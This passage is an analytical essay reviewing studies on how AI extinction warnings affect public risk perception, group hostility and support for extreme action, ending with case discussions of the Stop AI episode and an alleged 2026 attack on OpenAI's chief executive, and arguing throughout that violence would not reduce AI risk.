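*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not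 in tone.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Reading five headlines can therefore raise perceived risk slightly, which is consistent with the argument's first premise.

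Reading catastrophic headlines about AI mostly did not reduce concern about its present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. The main exception was the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

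In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This may be one reason the headlines did not distract them from the immediate harms. People who read that AI might end humanity can still worry about losing their jobs to it.

In discussing Hoes and Gilardi's result, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that attention may be scarcer in a legislature or newsroom than in one person's mind. The result leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulation or whose expertise counts. A parliament that spends a month on one AI bill has less time for another, even if its members care about both subjects.

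Critics also say that extinction warnings create hype, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) counters that ChatGPT's release may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and that more investment would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. These objections cast doubt on the critics' causal claim but don't rule it out.

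#### An evening at Harvard

A long discussion might change people's minds more than a few headlines would. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which Soares co-wrote, argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

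About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Among those 89, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose by about six percentage points, and 54 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the next one up.

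People who were new to the subject moved most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert result comes from only two people who lowered their estimates. The rest of the pattern is more convincing. It may be because newcomers had heard fewer of the arguments, or because they were more easily swayed by a confident speaker.

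The results from this evening may not generalise, for several reasons. The audience was self-selected and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to skip the second, the measured average change is too high. Both people who ran the study had also been on stage, and one was promoting his own argument.

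The audience was also asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. After the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The event may have made sympathetic people more committed, but these results don't show how a sceptical audience would respond to the same talk.

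Confidence rose along with the estimates, especially among newcomers. Greater confidence might help someone take part in a campaign, but it could also make them less willing to compromise with people who give lower estimates. The surveys did not measure intentions, and nobody followed up with the audience later. The evidence therefore supports the first premise, that warnings can raise perceived risk, much better than it supports the second.

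### Reminders of death and defence of the group

Terror management theory offers an explanation of why frightened people might turn on outsiders. It builds on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that, without culture to protect them, people would be paralysed by the knowledge that they will die. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* that, according to the theory, people protect themselves by believing in a worldview that gives life meaning and by feeling that they live up to its standards. On this theory, someone who threatens the worldview also threatens the protection it gives.

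Researchers test the theory by reminding people of their own death and then measuring their attitudes, a procedure called mortality salience. Treger, Benau and Timko describe the standard version in *Not so terrifying after all?* (2023). Some participants write about their own death, while others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, both groups might rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

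The distraction matters because the theory divides people's defences into two stages. According to *When You Become a Superman*, people who are consciously thinking about death try to suppress the thought or tell themselves that death is far away. Once the thought has left their attention, they defend their worldview. A voter who reads an extinction estimate might therefore dismiss it at first and later become slightly more nationalistic, without connecting the two.

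It isn't obvious, though, what the theory predicts about warnings of human extinction. A nation or religion can offer people a kind of immortality because it will outlive them, but human extinction would end every nation and religion as well. A warning of it might make people cling to their group more tightly, or it might make doing so seem pointless.

#### War, climate and authoritarian attitudes

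In 2006, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues applied terror management theory to political violence. Iranian students who had thought about their own death preferred a fellow student who supported martyrdom attacks on the United States to one who opposed them. Students in the control group preferred the opponent. In a second experiment, reminders of death made conservative American students more supportive of extreme military force, but had no such effect on liberal students. Both experiments measured students' attitudes toward violence rather than their behavior.

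Pyszczynski's group later found that thinking about global climate change could lower support for war. This is one of the few experimental results that directly support the hope that extinction warnings will unite people, because a danger to all of humanity seemed to make people less hostile to an enemy. But in 2012 Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported that reminding people in Germany and Britain how climate change could harm their own country increased authoritarian attitudes.

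The results may differ because Pyszczynski's participants thought about a global catastrophe, whereas Fritsche's thought about what would happen to their own nation. If both results are right, a warning about AI should bring people together when it concerns humanity and make them more authoritarian when it concerns their country. But the experiments also used different samples and measures, and results in this field have often failed to replicate.

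#### The replication record

Even before the failed replications, critics complained that almost any result could fit the theory. Researchers had reported that reminders of death increased helping, tolerance and compassion, but also aggression, punishment and materialism. Some defenders replied that people follow whichever social norm is most prominent in their minds. In one experiment, thinking about death made people more pacifist, but only if a word puzzle had first brought pacifism to mind.

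If this idea were true, campaigners could attach a norm of cooperation to every extinction warning and expect fear to strengthen that norm. Schindler and colleagues pooled 64 estimates of the effect and found an average of 0.34 standard deviations. When they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor positive results, their estimates of the average effect fell to between −0.36 and 0.15. In one of their models, a nonsignificant result was only 5% as likely to be published as a significant one.

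More than half of the significant results the team examined had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, just under the usual threshold. A solid effect normally produces many more values close to zero. Fritsche was a co-author, so this criticism did not come only from outsiders. The team still thinks a small effect is possible, because correction methods can overshoot and many experiments may have used norms that their participants didn't care about.

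The broader claim that reminders of death make people defend their worldview has more support on paper. A meta-analysis of 277 experiments found an average effect of 0.75, and a later reanalysis reduced this to 0.32 or 0.61, depending on the correction. But larger and more careful experiments have often found nothing:

- Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated an experiment that had used about ten people per group. They tested 128 volunteers and found no evidence of the effect.
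- Another team ran two laboratory studies and an online study with 1,356 people, and found no evidence of it either.
- Treger and colleagues published a further set of failed replications in 2023.

The best-known failed replication is Many Labs 4, which repeated one classic experiment in many laboratories. Schindler and colleagues report that, across 17 laboratories and 1,550 people, it found no significant effect of mortality salience on a standard measure of worldview defence. Pyszczynski and two other researchers replied that the project had departed from its registered plan by including laboratories with too few participants. They argued that the effect appeared in laboratories that met the planned minimum and followed the original researchers' advice.

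The complaint about procedure is reasonable, because a registered plan is supposed to stop researchers from deciding afterwards which data to count. But if the effect appears only when certain laboratories are included, it is probably small or limited to narrow conditions. The defenders' reply also can't account for the failures in other experiments.

Research on fear appeals has also tested terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, 89 of which involved messages that mentioned death. Terror management theorists had predicted that mentioning death would make a message more or less effective depending on whether the recommended behaviour boosted people's self-esteem, and that such messages would work better after a delay. Here too, the data did not support the theory's predictions, though most of the samples concerned health behaviour and so are weak evidence about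 hostility to outsiders.

The findings on war and authoritarianism are therefore too uncertain to count as evidence that an extinction estimate will make its readers more violent or more peaceful. They do suggest hypotheses worth testing with larger, preregistered experiments, particularly that people respond differently to a threat to humanity than to a threat to their country. Critics who expect alarm to strengthen group loyalties have somewhat better evidence in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, where reading about a common enemy made Republicans less willing to learn from a supposed Democrat.

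## Belief that the end is near and support for extreme measures

The experiments on fear measured alarm that lasted a few minutes, but many people believe for years that the world is about to end. Psychologists have recently asked what these people want done about it. An apocalyptic belief is a belief that the world as we know it will end, including some view of when it will end, what will cause it and what will result. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% doesn't hold one, because they think humanity will probably survive. But a person who reads enough such estimates may come to expect extinction, and critics worry about what that person will then support.

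### Five dimensions of apocalyptic belief

Earlier studies mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, developed a 25-item questionnaire that separates five dimensions:

- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human cause, or how far human actions will bring it about
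- divine cause, or how far God or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence the believer has over what happens
- valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some people use "the end" to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet. A person can therefore score high on believing the end is near without thinking human extinction is likely.

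The team developed the questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. The main study, in mid-2025, surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Participants described their beliefs about the end of the world, then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). They rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

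"Extreme action" in this study covered three options, which Felton (2026) quotes in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*: spending 10% of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. The first would cost about $3 trillion a year, roughly three times what the United States spends on its military. Only a government could take the first two actions. An overthrow would probably involve force, but a person can support one on a questionnaire without being willing to hurt anybody. The study therefore measured support for drastic public measures, and its results can't show who would commit private violence.

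About 29% of participants said the world would end in their lifetime. The five dimensions had different links with what people wanted done:

| Belief | Support for extreme action | Other link |
|---|---|---|
| The end is close | Higher | Sees global risks as more severe |
| Humans will cause it | Higher in some accounts of the study | Sees global risks as more severe |
| God or a supernatural force will cause it | Lower | |
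| I have some control over it | Higher | Tolerates more risk |
| It will ultimately be good | Higher | Tolerates more risk |

Summaries of the study differ on whether believing that humans will cause the end is linked to support for extreme action, so this result is uncertain. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and Felton both report that link. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, links the belief only to seeing risks as more severe. The university's statement covers this belief and the belief that the end is near in the same sentence, so the belief that the end is near may account for the link with extreme action.

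The five beliefs together explained roughly 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were and 16% of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). That is a correlation of about 0.4, which is substantial for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The article doesn't report how much the beliefs explained of people's support for extreme action, which matters most here, so the size of that effect is unclear. It also contrasts these percentages with the less than 6% that political conservatism explains, but they are not comparable because the 6% figure refers to differences in apocalyptic belief itself.

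All of these links are correlations, because the researchers assigned the risks at random but couldn't assign the beliefs. The links remained after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but something else might still explain them. For example, a person who already hates the government may find it easy both to believe that the world is ending and to support an overthrow.

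#### Drastic measures and personal effort

These results suggest that people who think the end is near don't give up on the future. That seems to conflict with the experiment in which gloomy climate messages led people to do less of a tedious task that paid for trees. Billet himself says, in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, that the dread of climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle the problem. The findings may be compatible, because supporting martial law in a survey takes no effort, and someone who feels personally helpless might be more eager for the government to do something drastic.

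People who expected a good end supported extreme action more, which Billet and colleagues found puzzling because such people have less reason to prevent the end. These people may have been more supportive because the list of extreme actions included overthrowing the social order, which could appeal to someone who expects something better to replace it.

People who attributed the end to God were less willing to support drastic measures, presumably because they thought humans couldn't or shouldn't interfere. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, however, describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, and cites a study of young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as renewal more than destruction.

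A warning about extinction from AI describes an end that is close, bad and caused by humans. If the correlations are causal, such a warning should increase support for emergency measures among people who accept it. People who think God controls the end may be much less willing to accept those measures. The warning might then make an international agreement more urgent for a government but harder to get approved at home.

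### Nihilism, fundamentalism and activism

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) examines more directly how people respond to the prospect of extinction. It reports an early 2013 survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with quotas to make each national sample representative by age, sex and region. Participants rated the chance that humans would be wiped out within 100 years and said whether they agreed with six statements, a strong and a weak version of each of three responses: nihilism (losing belief in a social or moral order), fundamentalism (retreating into certainty) and activism (trying to change how society works).

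The average estimate was about 25%, and 24% of people put the risk at 50% or more. The two groups below agreed with the activist statements about equally, but people who gave high estimates were more likely to agree with the other statements.

| Statement, in shortened form | Agreement among people who put extinction below 50% | Agreement among people who put it at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love (strong nihilism) | 44% | 60% |
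| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future (weak nihilism) | 32% | 38% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil (strong fundamentalism) | 29% | 58% |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings (weak fundamentalism) | 31% | 47% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life (strong activism) | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a global movement for peace, fairness and sustainability (weak activism) | 69% | 65% |

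This counts against the hope that higher estimates lead people to work together. The largest difference is for the statement about good and evil, which is also the closest to extremism because it describes people as two sides headed for a fight. A general tendency to agree with survey statements can't easily explain the pattern, because it should have raised agreement with the activist statements too.

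The direction of causation is uncertain, though. Someone who believes in a final battle between good and evil has a reason to give a high chance of extinction. Americans were the most likely both to give a high estimate and to expect such a battle. Randle's *Many fear the worst for humanity* attributes this to the strength of Christian fundamentalism in the country. If this is right, religion explains part of the link, and a secular warning about AI would not necessarily strengthen belief in a final battle.

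The statements are also a crude measure of the three responses. Looking after one's family is hardly nihilism, and a person can agree that we need to "transform our worldview" without doing anything. People could also agree with more than one response. Among those who gave a high estimate, at least 37% must have agreed with both the strong nihilist statement and the strong activist one, because 60% and 77% add up to 137%. Randle and Eckersley think most people want profound change whether or not they expect extinction, which would explain why activism hardly varied.

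The public's average estimate in 2013 was already higher than the 10% median that AI researchers gave more than a decade later. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the public was asked about every possible cause over a century. Randle and Eckersley think people were expressing a general loss of faith in the future rather than a considered assessment of particular risks. If so, publishing a lower figure for one risk might frighten these people very little, but it could still give them a definite cause for a vague fear, and someone to blame.

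### Threat, polarisation and unlawful protest

An experiment can show more clearly whether a threat makes people willing to break the law. In *Associations Between Perceived Societal Polarisation and (Extreme) Non‐Normative Attitudes and Behaviour*, Kesberg, Feddes and colleagues (2025) told 982 people in Britain to imagine they were Southerners in a country called Bovenland, where Southerners had fewer jobs, lower incomes and worse access to healthcare than Northerners.

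Participants read three newspaper articles about government decisions, for instance on energy costs. Half of them read that the decisions harmed the Southerners. The articles also included opinion polls showing either a country split between two extremes or one where most people held moderate views. After each article, participants divided 100 points among four responses. The responses to the energy article were doing nothing, signing a petition, blocking the entrance to an energy company, and calling for a violent demonstration outside politicians' homes.

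When the government threatened the Southerners, the average number of points for doing nothing fell from 46.2 to 32.8. Lawful protest rose from 41.3 to 47.3 points and unlawful protest from 11.5 to 14.1. Kesberg and colleagues describe the figures for unlawful protest as including violent protest. But points for the four responses have to add up to 100, and the missing points, about 1 without a threat and about 6 with one, are probably those for violence. If so, the threat increased support for violence several times over from a very low level.

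Polarisation had much less effect. Seeing that the country was divided did not make people more willing to break the law, and it slightly increased lawful protest. When there was no threat, it also made people trust the government more, perhaps because they trusted each other less. This counts against the idea that division alone pushes people to break the law. However, the polls showed disagreement over policy and may not have made participants dislike anyone, so the experiment is a weak test of affective polarisation.

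The experiment also described a government harming one group rather than a threat shared by everyone. Kesberg and colleagues suggest future research could test whether an environmental catastrophe has the same effect. People may see the danger from AI as a shared threat or as harm that others are imposing on them. Someone who thinks companies are risking everyone's lives while the government lets them is in a similar position to the Southerners. In the experiment, the threat reduced trust in the government, and people with less trust favoured unlawful action more. People may therefore have less reason to break the law if they trust a company or government to act on a warning.

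### Movements that waited and movements that attacked

Hardly anyone who expects the end of the world becomes violent. In a 2010 Pew poll cited by Torres (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 41% of Americans, or nearly 100 million adults, thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Even if a thousand of them had committed violence because of this belief, that would be only about one in 100,000. An explanation of the violence therefore has to include something that most believers lack.

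In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (1998), Wessinger writes that scholars of religion use the term "millennialism" for the hope for a collective salvation, on earth or in heaven. She draws on movements that expected this salvation soon. Her *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024) points out that many such movements do no harm, while some resort to violence and others get caught up in it through their dealings with outsiders.

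Wessinger's book (2000) divides the movements involved in violence into three kinds. Fragile groups start violence because of internal weaknesses and opposition from the surrounding culture. Assaulted groups come under attack from police who consider them dangerous. Revolutionary movements have a theology that calls for violence, and Wessinger considers these potentially the most violent. The distinction affects how cases should be counted. For example, about 80 Branch Davidians died after American federal agents raided their compound near Waco, Texas, in 1993, and attributing all of those deaths to apocalyptic belief would be misleading.

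#### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group that attacked outsiders. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted a world war that his followers would survive to rebuild civilisation. Many lived in closed communes and cut ties with their families. Asahara also told them the Japanese and American governments were attacking them with poison gas. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

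The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) attributes Aum's attack to apocalyptic belief and a leader fixated on enemies. On this account, the group hoped to start a world war and make its own prophecy come true. A more practical explanation is that Asahara wanted to stop an imminent police raid. Both motives may have played a part, but fear of the raid can't explain all of the group's violence, because members had murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son, more than five years earlier.

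#### What distinguished the violent groups

Accounts of movements that believe the end is near suggest four conditions that might turn that belief into violence: a named enemy, an urgent deadline, a special role for the group, and isolation from people who might disagree. J. M. Berger, who studies extremism, treats the enemy as central, arguing that extremists describe a crisis, blame it on an out-group and offer hostile action against that out-group as the solution.

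| Movement | Named human enemy | Deadline | Special role | Isolation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of William Miller, United States | Not central | 22 October 1844 | To warn others and be ready | Low | Dispersed or formed new churches |
| Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas | Not central | March 1998 | To prepare for God's arrival | Moderate | Largely dispersed |
| Heaven's Gate, California | Not central | A comet's approach in 1997 | To leave for a higher existence | High | 39 members killed themselves |
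| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Governments and critics | A war before about 2000 | To survive and rebuild | High | Attacked outsiders |

Expecting the world to end on a set date isn't enough to make a group violent. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on a particular day, and some left their crops in the fields because they thought they wouldn't need them. When the day passed, many went back to their old churches. Isolation and belief in a special role may make a group more dangerous to its own members, as in Heaven's Gate, but of these three groups only Aum Shinrikyo also had human enemies it wanted to fight.

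Four cases can't establish this, especially when the outcomes are already known. Some groups that had an enemy never carried out a massacre. The Montana Freemen, an armed group that rejected the authority of the American government, held out against the FBI on a remote ranch for 81 days in 1996, then surrendered peacefully after long negotiations. How the authorities behave probably affects the outcome too, and a raid can appear to confirm a leader's claims of persecution.

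Billet's dimensions help explain why religious belief can lead some people to wait and others to attack. Someone who leaves the end to God has little reason to intervene, which fits the finding that belief in a divine cause is associated with less support for extreme action. Aum's leader believed in a divine plan but also had a strong sense of personal control, because he thought the prophecy needed his help. This combination is rare, so survey averages provide little information about it.

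Aum is also an imperfect guide to secular fears of extinction because its leaders welcomed a catastrophe, expecting to survive it. People who fear extinction expect no paradise afterwards and want to prevent it. They therefore lack one motive for violence but may have another, since an attacker can believe he is defending everyone. This second motive is relevant to attacks linked to fear of AI.

### The climate movement as a test

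The climate movement has not produced much violence despite widespread dread about the future, which suggests that dread alone is not enough to make people violent. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Climate protest groups have also chosen names such as Extinction Rebellion and the Last Generation.

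Attacks on people by climate activists are nevertheless rare. Activists have blocked roads, glued themselves to buildings and thrown soup at paintings behind glass. Kesberg and colleagues mention climate activists who blocked highways, but their examples of protests with violent elements come from other causes. Some radical environmentalists have gone further and destroyed property. Arson by the Earth Liberation Front caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s, but the group's attacks killed nobody and its guidelines told members to avoid harming people.

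Three of the four conditions are present to some degree. Climate activists name fossil-fuel companies and politicians as opponents. After a UN report in 2018, many said the world had twelve years left to act. Some also see themselves as the last generation that can prevent disaster. Isolation is missing, since most activists live among family, colleagues or classmates who don't share all their views. This suggests that isolation matters a lot, or that the other three conditions are weaker causes than the history of violent sects implies.

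Other features of the movement might explain its restraint equally well. Extinction Rebellion makes nonviolence a condition of acting in its name, so it presumably attracts people who already reject violence and puts pressure on those who don't. Protest also gives frightened people something to do. *Bushfires, coronavirus and economic turmoil provoke existential fears for humanity's future* (Eckersley, 2020) quotes Greta Thunberg as saying that she had no energy and no friends before she began her school strike, and that the strike gave her life meaning. For someone like her, dread led to public activism, where others could join in and argue about tactics.

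Some mass murderers have written about environmental decline. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist. Later that year, a gunman in El Paso, Texas, killed 23 people and complained in his manifesto about the overuse of resources. Both men chose their victims out of hatred of immigrants or Muslims, and neither came from the climate movement. They may have used environmental decline mainly to justify killing people they already hated. Their cases fit the view that a named enemy matters more than dread, though they don't establish whether either man would have killed without that dread.

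The climate movement's record is only partly reassuring about AI. Billions of people produce greenhouse gases, including the activists themselves, so killing an oil executive would do almost nothing to stop climate change. But only a small number of companies and researchers build the most advanced AI systems, so someone who fears extinction could more easily convince himself that attacking one person or building would prevent it, even if competitors would quickly continue the work.

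## Violence in the name of preventing extinction by AI

People who doubt the warnings about AI sometimes say that anyone who really believed them would already be attacking AI companies. They usually want to show that believers are insincere, or that the belief itself is dangerous. A would-be attacker could reason in the same way and reach the opposite conclusion, that he ought to act. Both uses of the argument need four premises:

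1. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is high.
2. Violence against the people or companies building AI would lower that risk.
3. No less harmful way of lowering it remains.
4. No moral rule forbids the violence.

Someone who believes the risk is high can consistently reject violence if they reject any of the other premises. The peaceful behaviour of most people who believe the risk is high is therefore not evidence that they are insincere.

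### Would violence lower the risk?

Unlike sceptics, people who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more can't reject the argument for violence by saying the risk is tiny. They usually reply that violence would not make anyone safer.

AI developers are replaceable. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival disappeared, that would delay the most advanced AI by about three months. The company's researchers would find other jobs, and the new leader might be less careful. Scher and colleagues guess that even a pause by the whole United States would hold only until a Chinese company caught up about six months later, and violence by individuals could hardly achieve more than that.

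An attack could also increase the risk of extinction. Opponents of regulation could use the attack to discredit everyone who wants AI slowed down, and a government could use it to justify a crackdown on protest. Officials might start to treat AI mainly as a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder to achieve. Employees with doubts about their company's work might stop talking to outside critics.

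The huge number of lives at stake doesn't by itself justify violence, because it multiplies the harm from a backlash as much as the benefit of an attack. Suppose an attacker thinks his attack has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. In a population of eight billion, that is 80,000 expected lives saved. But if there is also a 2% chance that the backlash will raise the risk by the same amount, the net effect is an expected loss of 80,000 lives. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which is larger.

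#### Radical flanks

Some activists concede that extreme tactics are unpopular but hope that these tactics make moderates look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme members on its moderates, which can help or harm the moderates.

There is some evidence that radical tactics can help the moderates in a movement. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside funding for moderate American civil rights organisations grew as more radical groups became prominent. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical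 tactics did not produce this effect.

Other studies have found that violence damages a movement. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were running a survey in Barcelona in 2016 when riots broke out, and found that support for the Spanish protest movement 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower afterwards. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock later found that armed groups operating alongside a nonviolent campaign had no consistent direct effect on its success, but that campaigns with such groups tended to have lower participation, which made success less likely.

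None of this research applies directly to AI. Chenoweth's campaigns sought independence or a change of government rather than the regulation of an industry. Movements may also turn to violence because they are already losing. Simpson and colleagues measured what people thought of the moderates, not whether a law or treaty followed. Their result also depends on people being able to tell moderates from radicals. The two best-known American protest groups focused on AI are PauseAI and Stop AI. Many people have presumably never heard of either, and after an attack they might well assume that the groups are the same.

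### Other means and moral limits

The premise that no less harmful means remain depends a lot on how soon a person expects extinction. Someone who expects it within months may conclude that parliaments are too slow, whereas twenty years would leave time for several elections. But extinction estimates rarely come with a reliable date. Even if every lawful method had failed, that would not be evidence that violence works.

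Many people think killing is wrong even when it would have good results overall. Most accounts of self-defence allow force against an attacker, but only if the threat is imminent, the force is necessary and proportionate, and the target is responsible for the threat. Attacking a programmer at an AI company doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. If the risk of extinction by AI is estimated at 10%, there is a 90% chance that the industry will not wipe out humanity, and one employee contributes only a small part of the risk.

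People who judge actions purely by their results also have reasons to reject private violence. If everyone who calculated a large enough danger were free to attack, people with opposite fears could attack each other. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure most diseases might calculate that pausing AI development would lead to millions of deaths, and so have the same excuse for attacking people who campaign for a pause.

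Acting alone is also risky when many people have considered the same question. Suppose an attack would not help, and 1,000 people who fear extinction each consider whether it would. If each has a 0.1% chance of getting the answer wrong, independently of the rest, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the person who acts is likely to be the one who made the mistake. So if someone favors an attack but nearly everyone who shares his fears thinks it would be wrong, he should suspect his own reasoning.

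#### Private violence and state enforcement

Critics often cite a 2023 Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. In the article, he argued for an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that violated the ban, by airstrike if necessary.

That is a call for violence, but by states enforcing an agreement. Nearly every law ultimately depends on the threat of force, and people who want the police to stop drunk drivers are not asking private citizens to shoot those drivers. A government can announce its rules in advance, so anyone can avoid the penalty by complying. Courts and voters can also hold it to account to some extent.

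The distinction between enforcement by states and private attacks is less clear when the data centre is in a country that never signed the treaty. That country has not consented to enforcement, no court would have much authority over the dispute, and a strike could start a war. A person can consistently support state enforcement and reject private attacks, but still has to explain why enforcement would not be more dangerous than what it is meant to stop. Some readers may also remember that the danger is great enough to justify bombing but forget that only states are supposed to do it.

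### The Stop AI episode

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, and its American branch bans illegal protest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law without violence, for example by chaining themselves to the doors of OpenAI. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, and police arrested several of its protesters in February 2025 for blocking OpenAI's doors.

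In November 2025, Kirchner fell out with other members of Stop AI over the wording of their messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, says that Kirchner then demanded access to the group's funds and punched him several times when he refused. Hall also says that Kirchner, frustrated by slow progress, told him that he had given up on nonviolence. The group expelled Kirchner and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers.

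On 21 November, Stop AI members found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty, and warned the large AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices that day. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* describes an allegation on a police recording that the suspect might have bought weapons. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to murder people at several OpenAI offices. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he owned a weapon, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an active threat. Nobody attacked the offices. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

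The only violence alleged here was against a fellow activist, in a quarrel about money. The episode is better evidence that someone who feared extinction may have considered violence than that such fear led to an attack. Friends said that Kirchner was under great strain and often talked about AI killing his sister. In a notice for a press conference on the day he disappeared, which Techdirt quotes, he compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing the murder of people he loved. But he was defending the blockade of a door, and other members who took part in it stayed committed to nonviolence and reported him to the police.

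### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a clearer case because prosecutors say the suspect wrote down his reasons. Their account rests largely on an FBI agent's affidavit (Villalobos, 2026, *Criminal Complaint*), and no court has tested it.

According to the affidavit, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at Altman's property in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026 and set a gate alight. Less than 90 minutes later, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff there said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him at the scene, and nobody was hurt at either place.

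Police say they found a three-part document on the suspect. According to Villalobos, the first part acknowledged an attempt to kill Altman, encouraged others to commit crimes, and listed names and addresses of what appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed the danger of human extinction from AI, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The suspect also appears to have emailed a version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

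If he wrote the document, he made most of the argument set out above. The document presents extinction as near and killing executives as a response. The agent's summary doesn't indicate how he thought their deaths would stop other companies, but it covers only what the FBI needed to justify an arrest.

#### The charges and the defence

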